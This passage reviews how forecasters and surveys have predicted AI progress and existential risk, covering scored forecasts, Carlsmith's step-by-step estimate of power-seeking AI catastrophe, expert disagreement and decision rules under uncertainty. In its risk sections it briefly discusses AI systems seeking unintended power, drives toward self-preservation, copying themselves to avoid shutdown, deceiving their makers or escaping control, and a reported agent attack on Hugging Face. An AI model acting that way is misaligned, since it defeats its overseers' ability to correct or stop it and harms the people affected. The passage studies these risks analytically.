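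A pull towards 50 per cent can't explain why researchers who named probabilities and those who named years gave different dates. It would make the probabilities for 10 and 50 years too similar, but it wouldn't change the date at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. Either the researchers who named probabilities drifted towards some lower number, or those who named years stayed too close to the present. Grace and colleagues do not know which form of the question is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. The published date of 2047 depends partly on that choice. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that other choices matter too, such as combining individual forecasts by their median instead of their mean.

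In the 2025 journal version of the study, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe a third method. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they joined it, and projected that rate forward. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the survey's forecast of 24 years for every task than to its forecast of 93 years for every job.

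### Forecasts that have come due

We need forecasts with known outcomes to tell whether the experts underestimated or overestimated the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores predictions that 169 people made between June and October 2022 in a tournament that rewarded accuracy. Eighty of them were experts in subjects such as AI, climate and pandemics, and 89 were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. On the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

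In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Their squared errors were 0.95 and 0.84, whereas a forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. However, a perfectly calibrated person who makes 43 separate predictions at 2.3 per cent should expect about one of the events to happen, and people noticed this question because the result was surprising.

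Many researchers also expected AI to take decades to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. Researchers in the 2023 survey put this 27 years away. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that when AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 researchers again in December 2024, their median date was about 2054. Todd also reports that AI solved one of the seven, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026.

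A third group did better on nearly the same question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports the views of 339 experts from industry, universities and government, whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys monthly. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. This is a respectable forecast, though helping to solve a problem is easier than solving it alone.

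The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a new set of questions that the panel answered in April and May 2026. One concerned the time horizon, a measure from the AI-testing organization METR of how long a software task, in hours of a skilled person's work, a model can complete at a given success rate. When the survey opened, the best model could do 1.5-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time. The median expert expected the time horizon at that success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

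Todd, a British writer on AI who belongs to the panel, collected other forecasts and compared them with events.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
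| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two sets of problems were higher than most of the panel's but still far too low. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to eighteen. His ranking is rougher than the tournament's because leaders choose what to predict and seldom give probabilities. Superforecasters may have learned from their mistakes. In the spring of 2026, they expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80 per cent success by 2028, while the panel's experts expected 2030.

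Not every forecast was too slow. Todd and most others correctly expected AI to have little effect on total economic output or employment by now.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, describes a forecast that looked wrong within weeks. In January 2026 the best model could complete five-hour software tasks half the time. The length of task that models could complete at that success rate had been doubling slightly less than twice a year, which implied a little under 20 hours by December. Recent progress seemed faster, so Cotra guessed 24 hours, with a 60 per cent chance that the figure would fall between 15 and 40. In February a new model reached about 12 hours, so more than half of the doublings she had expected for the year had already happened. In March she raised her forecast to over 100 hours.

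The February figure was very uncertain, since METR's 95 per cent range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra also thought METR might struggle to create tasks long enough to measure the best models through the end of the year, so it may never be clear which of her two forecasts was closer.

### Forecasts that ran too fast

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a detailed scenario in which AI takes over programming, then AI research, and far surpasses people by the end of 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for this, but thought it would more likely than not happen later.

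Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, changes that take six months in the scenario would take about nine in reality. By July 2026, with more data, they put the pace at about 75 per cent. The original grading would also have given 75 per cent if it had averaged over individual predictions instead of categories, so the score depends partly on how the results are combined.

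The AI 2027 scenario was too fast on some measures but too slow on others. It had the best AI solving 85 per cent of the software problems in the SWE-bench Verified test by mid-2025, but the real figure was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. According to Todd, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year by September 2026, when the scenario had the leading company earning $38 billion. He counts AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts of the period, despite its fast pace.

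Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey from the start of 2025, in which people who expected rapid progress did well. Three people from the AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Each did worst on a question where they had expected AI to improve faster than it did.

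### What explains the misses?

Laboratory experiments have found that people underestimate exponential growth, and Todd admits to a version of this mistake. He had not fully appreciated that a rise in a test score from 2 to 4 per cent can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. A score that starts at 2 per cent and doubles four times reaches 32 per cent, but someone who assumes it gains 2 points each time would expect only 10.

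The median expert on the panel, however, seems to have expected the time horizon to grow exponentially rather than linearly, but at too slow a rate. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. If the horizon had already been doubling at that rate, extending a straight line through the previous eight months would have given only 2.3 hours. Cotra later judged that she had made the same mistake in January, in a forecast that explicitly stated the doubling.

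Participants in Wagenaar and Sagaria's experiments also typically used too small an exponent, but they could read the true rate from the numbers in front of them. The AI forecasters had to decide whether a recent acceleration would last. Todd writes that many of his forecasts were about halfway between the older, slower trend and the newer, faster one. Someone who can't tell which of two trends will continue has good reason to choose a forecast in between, though a pull towards a default could produce the same forecasts.

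Attenuation should make forecasts too low for whatever changes fastest and too high for whatever changes slowest. The 2025 survey fits this pattern. Forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue by a factor of about two, but expected 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified when the result was 81. However, even the best possible forecasts would show this pattern when questions are sorted by outcome, because the largest changes are partly due to causes no one could have foreseen.

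A better test is how forecasts change over time. A coherent forecaster can't predict which way her own forecast will move. If experts revised their dates earlier in every survey, they could have noticed and corrected the habit without learning anything new about AI. The actual revisions have gone in both directions. The forecast moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and the panel gave a slightly higher estimate of AI's importance in 2026. But when Grace and colleagues compared their latest results with those from 2016, 15 of the 18 milestones that appeared in both had moved later. So nobody in 2022 could have relied on a rule that AI arrives sooner than experts think.

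Missing information probably explains a good deal. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the researchers' predicted dates moved sharply after it. People inside AI companies also know about models outsiders have not seen. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to American adults and to the staff of Anthropic, where they did the research. Ninety-one per cent of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of American workers.

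In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The groups seem to disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about what would follow from it. But they differ in more than knowledge, since Anthropic's staff use AI for work that suits it, chose to join an AI company, and profit if it succeeds.

Incentives plausibly explain why company leaders predict too much too soon, since optimism helps them raise money, but they don't explain well why other forecasts were too slow. Superforecasters were rewarded for accuracy and had nothing obvious to gain from caution, yet Todd found that they underestimated AI the most.

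Some forecasting errors may reflect the limits of the tests more than the progress of AI or the skill of the forecasters. Gains on a test scored from 0 to 100 per cent must slow down near the top, so a forecaster who expects steady gains will be too low in the middle and too high at the end. The score on SWE-bench Verified was already 72 per cent when AI 2027 made its prediction. The time horizon has no upper limit, but METR's test set had only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the February model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Success on a test also does not guarantee success elsewhere. Todd gave only a 7 per cent chance of a Millennium Prize solution by the end of 2027, partly because he thought that solving hard problems with known answers might be much easier for AI than having new ideas.

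Of all this evidence, only the randomized wordings in the AI Impacts survey hold the facts fixed. They show that limited reasoning can double a forecast of the time remaining, at least when the event is decades away and hard to picture, but not that it caused the low forecasts for mathematics and programming. An experimenter could test that by giving some forecasters METR's results in hours and others the same results as a number of doublings. If those who saw doublings predicted longer horizons, as in Schonger and Sele's study of infections, missing facts could not explain the difference.

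Wording can also mislead those who report the answers. The panel's first report included a question on what percentage of panelists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of progress by 2030. In *Introducing LEAP*, the institute at first presented the average answer for "rapid", 23 per cent, as the chance of that scenario. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) pointed out that a predicted share of panelists is not the probability of a scenario. If everyone is sure that 23 per cent of the panel will choose "rapid", the chance that most of the panel will choose it is close to zero.

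### Many questions, few tests

The many forecasts that were too slow are weaker evidence than the same number of independent errors would be. Progress on the Olympiad, FrontierMath, the programming problems and the time horizon depended on whether AI would get much better at long chains of reasoning. It did, so anyone who had doubted this was wrong about all four.

If n forecast errors have the same variance and each pair has a correlation of r, their average has the same variance as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent errors. With ten questions and a correlation of 0.8, that is 10/8.2, or about 1.2, so ten misses in the same direction provide little more evidence than one.

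The forecasters are not independent either, because they read the same graphs and one another's essays, and several took part in more than one of these exercises. All the scored forecasts concern one technology over about four years. Over a longer period, forecasts have erred in both directions. Even Herbert Simon was too optimistic when he predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years.

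### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts themselves, and the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares their predictions about real events with those of superforecasters. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still modestly ahead. By July 2026 the best AI systems had probably caught up, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

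Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how people would do on today's questions. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is sound. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found another weakness. For some questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price in a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. Of 527 forecasters, none reliably beat the price they were given, and 442 did worse. On those questions, a system can score well just by repeating the price.

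A contest in which people and machines answer the same new questions avoids both problems. The forecasting site Metaculus has held several between professional forecasters and AI bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of the ten best bots finished 20 points per question behind the professionals in the spring of 2025, but only 0.26 points behind in the summer of 2026. A gap that small could easily be chance, but the contests are too noisy to prove the teams equal. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives margins of error of about nine to eleven points either way for the 2024 and 2025 rounds. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot in the summer of 2026.

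Bots did better in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to everyone, where a bot was in first place on 20 August 2026. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with a company that makes forecasting bots, thinks language models are close to the best human forecasters. A year earlier he had written that they could not compete. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) goes further and says that AI equals or beats the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. The claim that AI equals them seems well supported, but whether it beats them still depends on the contest.

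All these contests score each answer separately, so a bot could do well while giving answers that contradict one another. In late 2024, Daniel Paleka and colleagues tested for this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They asked models groups of logically related questions and calculated how much a bettor could win by exploiting contradictions in the answers, much as in a Dutch book. The models were often inconsistent, and the less consistent ones tended to be less accurate. De Neufville writes that today's bots understand that probabilities must add up to 100 per cent, but that is only the simplest of the rules that consistent forecasts must follow.

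Consistency matters most for conditional forecasts, which Alexander lists among the unsolved problems. His example is how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Only one party wins, so nobody can score the forecast for the other case. Whoever wins, we can still check whether the forecasts are consistent with each other. If a bot gives the Democrats a 60 per cent chance, and puts the risk of a crash at 20 per cent if they win and 10 per cent if they lose, it must put the overall risk at 16 per cent.

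## Judging catastrophic risk from AI with limited reasoning

Forecasts of an AI catastrophe are very hard to score. If civilization is intact in 2100, that will be only weak evidence for a forecast of a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe over a forecast of 50 per cent, because survival is only about twice as likely under the first. If civilization is not intact, there may be nobody left to compare the forecasts. For now we can only examine how people reach their figures.

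The usual name for such a figure is p(doom), a person's credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that no standard method exists for calculating it. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the AI pioneers Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton put it at 0 and about 50 per cent respectively, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of the danger for over twenty years, puts it at almost 100 per cent. The paper also splits p(doom) into four components, but it picks their values to reproduce overall guesses like these, so the breakdown cannot show whether any of the guesses is reasonable.

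### Lists of what must go wrong, or right

Suppose a catastrophe requires eight things to go wrong, and a forecaster gives each an 80 per cent probability, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The probability of all eight is 0.8⁸, or 17 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is 43 per cent. Hardly anyone can tell whether a claim about AI in 2060 deserves 80 or 90 per cent, yet choosing 90 instead of 80 for each step more than doubles the result.

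Suppose someone lists eight things that must all go right to avoid a catastrophe. If each has an 80 per cent chance, the chance of avoiding one is 17 per cent, so the risk is 83 per cent. If the list instead contains eight things that must all go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, the same probabilities give a risk of 17 per cent. A person who says "80 per cent" whenever a claim sounds fairly likely will therefore look like a pessimist with the first list and an optimist with the second. Listing more separate routes to disaster also raises the estimated risk. Four independent routes with a 5 per cent chance each give a risk of 19 per cent, and ten give 40 per cent. The extra routes may be real dangers that a shorter list left out, or fanciful ones that people are reluctant to put below 5 per cent.

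The wording of a survey question can affect estimates of catastrophic risk from AI. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked some AI researchers how probable it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5 per cent and the average was 16. They asked others how probable it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10 per cent and the average 19. Losing control is only one way for AI to cause that outcome, so the second set of answers should not be higher. The shift is modest, since most people answer in round numbers and a few respondents can therefore move the median from 5 to 10, but it is in the direction that most of the unpacking experiments would suggest.

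The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect among members of the public. The public's median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was a few per cent when the question was asked without examples, and less than one in a million when it included examples of very unlikely events, such as death by lightning. The examples may have helped people who had no feeling for small probabilities, but they may also have led people to think the researchers expected a tiny answer.

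### Six steps to 5 per cent

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is the best-known attempt to estimate the risk step by step. It covers only existential catastrophes before 2070 in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe, roughly, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

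| Step | Probability if the earlier steps hold |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and outdo the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
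| They go on to disempower nearly all of humanity for good | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | 5% |

Carlsmith asked readers to put very little weight on these numbers. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood, and when he tried low and high values for the steps, the total ranged from 1 to 40 per cent. The total is the product of the steps' probabilities, so small changes to several of them can change it a lot. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps raises the total to 12 per cent, and subtracting ten lowers it to under 2. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

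Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, asked reviewers for their own estimates. The philosopher David Thorstad's total was 0.00002 per cent, Daniel Kokotajlo's was 65 per cent, and Nate Soares's was at least 77 per cent. Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agrees in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the risk is at least 5 per cent but calls that figure "much too low". Assigning about 8 per cent to each of six steps would give Thorstad's total, and assigning about 96 per cent to each would give Soares's 77 per cent. The reviewers had all read the same argument, and dividing it into steps did not make their totals agree.

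Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders used the same method in a 2023 essay about when AI will arrive, rather than how dangerous it will be. They argued that there is less than a 1 per cent chance that AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They listed ten requirements, including better algorithms, cheap robots, enough computer chips, and no war or pandemic that derails progress. They gave each requirement a probability, ranging from 16 to 95 per cent, and multiplied these to get 0.4 per cent.

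### Does multiplying mislead?

Yudkowsky calls this way of reaching a very low figure the multiple-stage fallacy. One of his examples is Nate Silver's 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver divided the contest into six stages, gave Trump a 50 per cent chance of surviving each, and arrived at about 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination. One surprise can't refute an estimate of 2 per cent, but the method had a visible weakness, because a candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than people thought and so has a better than even chance in the fourth.

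Each probability should therefore be conditional on the earlier steps having happened, as Carlsmith's are. He admits that people may find it hard to imagine having learned that those steps happened, and so may treat the steps as less connected than they are. The error can be large. If a single cause decides all eight of the 80 per cent steps in the first example, they happen together or not at all, and the overall probability is 80 per cent instead of 17.

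Leaving out alternative routes also makes the overall estimate too low. Suppose each of eight steps has a 60 per cent chance of success, and there is a 30 per cent chance of getting round any step that fails. The chance of getting past each step is then 72 per cent, and the chance of getting past all eight is 7 per cent instead of 1.7 per cent.

A critic of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compared their method to adding up five random quantities and asking whether the sum will be above its average. The chance is one in two, but someone who requires every quantity to be above its own average will say one in 32. Strength in one factor can make up for weakness in another, as unusually efficient algorithms could make up for expensive chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that each of their probabilities assumed success in the earlier steps. This answers the objection that they treated the steps as independent,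 but does less to answer the objection that they left out alternative routes. Carlsmith accepts that his own total is a lower bound because it leaves out such routes, and would add a percentage point or two.

Carlsmith points out that skipping the steps, by using a short argument or guessing the conclusion directly, is also risky because it can hide how many things have to happen. The experiments with marbles support him, since people who didn't multiply overestimated the probability of a series of events. But the draws in those experiments were independent and there was only one way to win, and nobody knows how far either condition holds for AI.

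Carlsmith also rewrote his argument with three premises, giving them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again multiply to about 5 per cent. This is a weak check, because he deliberately kept his numbers consistent and was used to thinking in six steps. Giving the two versions to different people would be more informative.

### What the experts had heard

Carlsmith's reviewers knew his argument, but many AI experts may not. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people, about two-thirds of them academic researchers in AI and related fields. Field asked how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence and scalable oversight. Instrumental convergence is the claim that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. 21 per cent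 knew it well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name. For scalable oversight, which means keeping control of AI systems as they become more capable than people, the figures were 23 and 58 per cent.

People who knew these ideas tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn off AIs that misbehave, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

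If he is right, some experts may be unaware of certain dangers. But a person can consider an idea without knowing its name. Fifty-one per cent of Field's participants agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, though only 37 per cent knew even a little about the term. Worry may also lead people to read the research, rather than the research leading them to worry. Familiarity with instrumental convergence was only weakly correlated (−0.23) with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, and accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted took part.

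Field also gave each participant one of four short passages to read. Three were warnings about AI or other technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article. None had a clear effect on people's opinions. But only 87 people, divided among the four passages, completed this stage, so a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a one-hour public event at Harvard where Soares argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction and Kestin raised counterarguments. Of the 15 who had previously heard a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates of the risk and none lowered them. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and 2 lowered them.

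New arguments can evidently change the estimates of people who haven't heard them before, but so can a persuasive speaker, and an optimist might have lowered the same newcomers' estimates. Newcomers and experts gave similar estimates before the talk, which suggests that low estimates don't come from not knowing the arguments. This evidence is limited, though, because everyone there had chosen to attend a talk about AI and extinction.

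### Eight weeks of discussion

Scott Alexander suggested that many forecasters in the 2022 tournament had given low estimates of risk because they had barely encountered the arguments. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts worried about AI. For eight weeks the participants read background material and debated, online and by video, whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert 31.

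The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the median worried expert's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The sceptics did little to cause this fall. Of the six worried experts who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so the remaining gap was not due to ignorance of those arguments. The groups also agreed about how capable AI would become, with both giving about a 90 per cent chance that it would outperform humans in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed about what would happen next. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried experts started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans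 arrived. The median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 among the worried experts. The groups gave fairly similar probabilities, 30 and 40 per cent, to a set of very bad outcomes, including extinction, over the next thousand years.

Participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might reduce the disagreement between the groups. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points.

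In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that two people who start with the same credences and reason perfectly cannot go on disagreeing once their current credences are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. The groups in this study knew each other's figures and still disagreed, so they must have started from different credences, reasoned imperfectly or had other motives. The study cannot show which. Disagreement also persists on subjects other than AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about a third of scholars who had done research with an opponent reported that anyone's beliefs had shifted.

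### How much weight should a long argument have?

The worried experts put more weight on theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help anyone predict the future.

A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* sided with the sceptics. He wrote that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that if one fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, its supporters should suspect a flaw. He added that the supporters may also be biased, since being right would make them among the most important people in history. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They accept that forecasters can sometimes derive a probability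 from the record of similar events, or from a well-tested theory such as the one that predicts an asteroid's path. They argue that AI catastrophe has neither, so estimates rest only on personal judgement, and they think a government needs more than personal judgement to justify restricting people who disagree.

Those who favour caution reply that an argument with weak steps can still have a true conclusion, and that humanity could recover from an unnecessary delay but not from extinction. The sceptics' figure of 0.12 per cent also rests on a judgement that the past is a good guide to an unprecedented technology. Another reader of the institute's summary pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain it at length, whereas those who expect more of the same can point to the record. As the formula for flawed arguments shows, even a small chance of faulty reasoning can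 greatly raise a low estimate. A sceptic who gives her reasoning a one in twenty chance of being badly wrong, and puts the risk at 10 per cent if it is, should raise her estimate from 0.12 to about 0.6 per cent.

Both positions are hard to act on. Someone who ignores long arguments has to rely on precedent, and must still decide whether slow social change or the extinct mammals is the precedent that applies. Someone who calls for caution has to predict what the precautions will do. A pause might give researchers time to make AI safe, or it might let a less careful country take the lead and delay new medicines, and the argument for either prediction may itself be long.

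The gap between the groups may matter less for policy than its size suggests. One sceptic wrote that a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying should get the same response as a 25 per cent chance, because both were far too high.

### A best guess or a measure of ignorance

An official deciding whether to pay for a precaution has to compare its cost with the risk, and the simplest way is to use a single best guess of the probability of loss. If the precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $50 billion, it is worth buying when that probability is above 2 per cent. If she thinks 1 per cent and 19 per cent are equally likely to be the right probability, her best guess is 10 per cent, and she should buy it. Carlsmith prefers numbers to phrases like "significant risk" because readers can see what he thinks and more easily disagree productively.

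But a single guess doesn't show how easily it could have been different. Given the two groups' figures of 0.12 and 20 per cent, the official might take the ordinary average, which is 10 per cent. Or she might multiply them and take the square root, as Rasmussen's team did with its control rods, and get 1.5 per cent. She would buy the precaution at 10 per cent but not at 1.5 per cent.

With a range, she could see that the decision is this sensitive and judge when research is worth paying for. If she could find out before deciding whether 1 or 19 per cent was right, she would skip the precaution half the time and be $250 million better off on average. If she has to decide today, though, the range alone is not enough to determine what she should do.

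In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that probability is a poor way to express ignorance. In his example, someone has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. She knows that at least one side in six has a star, so her "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. She can rule out only two sides, so the "plausibility" of a star is 4/6. If she assumes that the hidden sides are like the ones she has seen, the probability is 1/3. Lohn recommends that officials keep asking experts for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

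The answers could reveal what a disagreement is about. In one of Lohn's examples, two groups put the risk of extinction at 25 per cent and 0.1 per cent, yet see equally little evidence that extinction will happen. They differ because the second group sees substantial evidence against it and the first sees almost none. They could then examine the case for safety instead of arguing about the case for catastrophe.

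Lohn's measures depend on arbitrary choices too. Someone who gave each hidden side of the die an even chance of having a star would put the probability at 42 per cent, not 33. The choices matter more when an analyst combines experts' judgments. If two experts are 15 and 20 per cent certain of a catastrophe and claim to know nothing about the remainder, their combined belief in a catastrophe is 32 per cent. If they instead count the remainder as certainty that there will be no catastrophe, it is 3 or 4 per cent, depending on how the analyst handles the conflict between them. Lohn calls this variety an important shortcoming. He also accepts that his questions, like requests for probabilities, are attempts to "quantify the unknowable". An official who learns that the belief in a catastrophe is near 0 and its plausibility near 1 still needs a rule for deciding what to do.

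### Good enough in most scenarios

In *Tough Enough?* (2022), Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad examine robust satisficing, a rule meant to work without probabilities. It extends Simon's idea of the good-enough option. Under this rule, officials choose a policy that does tolerably well across a wide range of scenarios. Analysts at the American research organization RAND apply it by using computers to test a plan against a great many possible futures, finding the ones in which it fails, and revising the plan.

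This is useful when people cannot agree on p(doom), because they may still agree that a policy is tolerable. Better computer security and prompt reporting of accidents, for example, would help whether AI turns out to be easy or hard to control. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise favour policies that are useful even if the risk of catastrophe is negligible.

An invented example shows a difficulty. An official scores three policies from 0 to 100 in three scenarios, and counts 40 as good enough.

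| Policy | AI is easy to control | Control takes effort | Control is very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Release in stages | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Long pause | 30 | 50 | 50 |

Full speed is good enough in one scenario, and the pause and staged release are good enough in two each. Suppose a colleague splits the last scenario in two, one in which AI systems deceive their makers and one in which they escape, and each policy scores the same in both as it did in the original. The pause is then good enough in three scenarios out of four, and staged release in only two. If the colleague had split the first scenario instead, staged release would have come out ahead.

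The official never stated a probability, but by counting scenarios she treated them as equally likely. Mogensen and Thorstad raise a similar worry, that robust satisficing may seem sensible only because people tacitly rely on probabilities. They also ask why officials should settle for a policy that is good enough instead of looking for the most robust one. Simon's reason, that searching takes effort, is a fair answer when there are too many policies to compare, but not when there are three. If Soares is right about the risk, policies mild enough for everybody to tolerate may not prevent the catastrophe.

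### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Guesses, ranges and scenarios all deal with possibilities that somebody has described. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson study what happens when someone thinks of a new one. In one example, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late, and you conclude they are having an affair. Someone then suggests that they are planning a surprise party for your birthday. This new possibility makes an affair less likely compared with an innocent friendship, rather than taking an equal share of probability from each. An official who leaves room for "something else" therefore cannot assume that her other estimates will keep their proportions when she finds out what it is.

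In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Steele and Stefánsson observe that people seem to learn in which situations they are likely to have overlooked something. A company could use its own record to estimate how much it overlooks. Suppose its safety team listed possible failures before each past release, and three-quarters of the serious failures that followed were on the list. If the dangers on its current list add up to a 3 per cent risk, raising the total to 4 per cent would allow for the same share of unlisted failures. This would help to correct the habit, seen in fault-tree experiments, of assigning too little probability to "all other problems". But the record covers failures that the company survived, and may be a poor guide to much larger ones. The company also cannot tell from this allowance which precaution to take.

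A developer that cannot foresee every failure may be able to choose a step it can undo. Releasing a system to a few users first, and keeping the ability to shut it down, protects against failures that nobody has imagined, as long as the first one is small enough to survive. This delays wider release, and a system that behaves well with a few users may still fail with many.

In his 2025 series of essays on unawareness, Anthony DiGiovanni doubts that an allowance for surprises solves the problem for people who want to do the most good for everyone, including those in the distant future. The effects they haven't thought of may be larger than those they have, and they can't justify assuming that the unknown effects cancel out. They may then have no grounds for ranking a policy above or below its alternative, which undermines the case for caution as much as the case for speed. Officials and companies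 usually have an easier task because they are mostly responsible to particular people over the next few years and can foresee more of the relevant effects.

The law can hold a company responsible for dangers it should have foreseen, even if it did not. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over an attack by the company's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that the state's attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replied that the case targets a problem every major AI lab faces, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).
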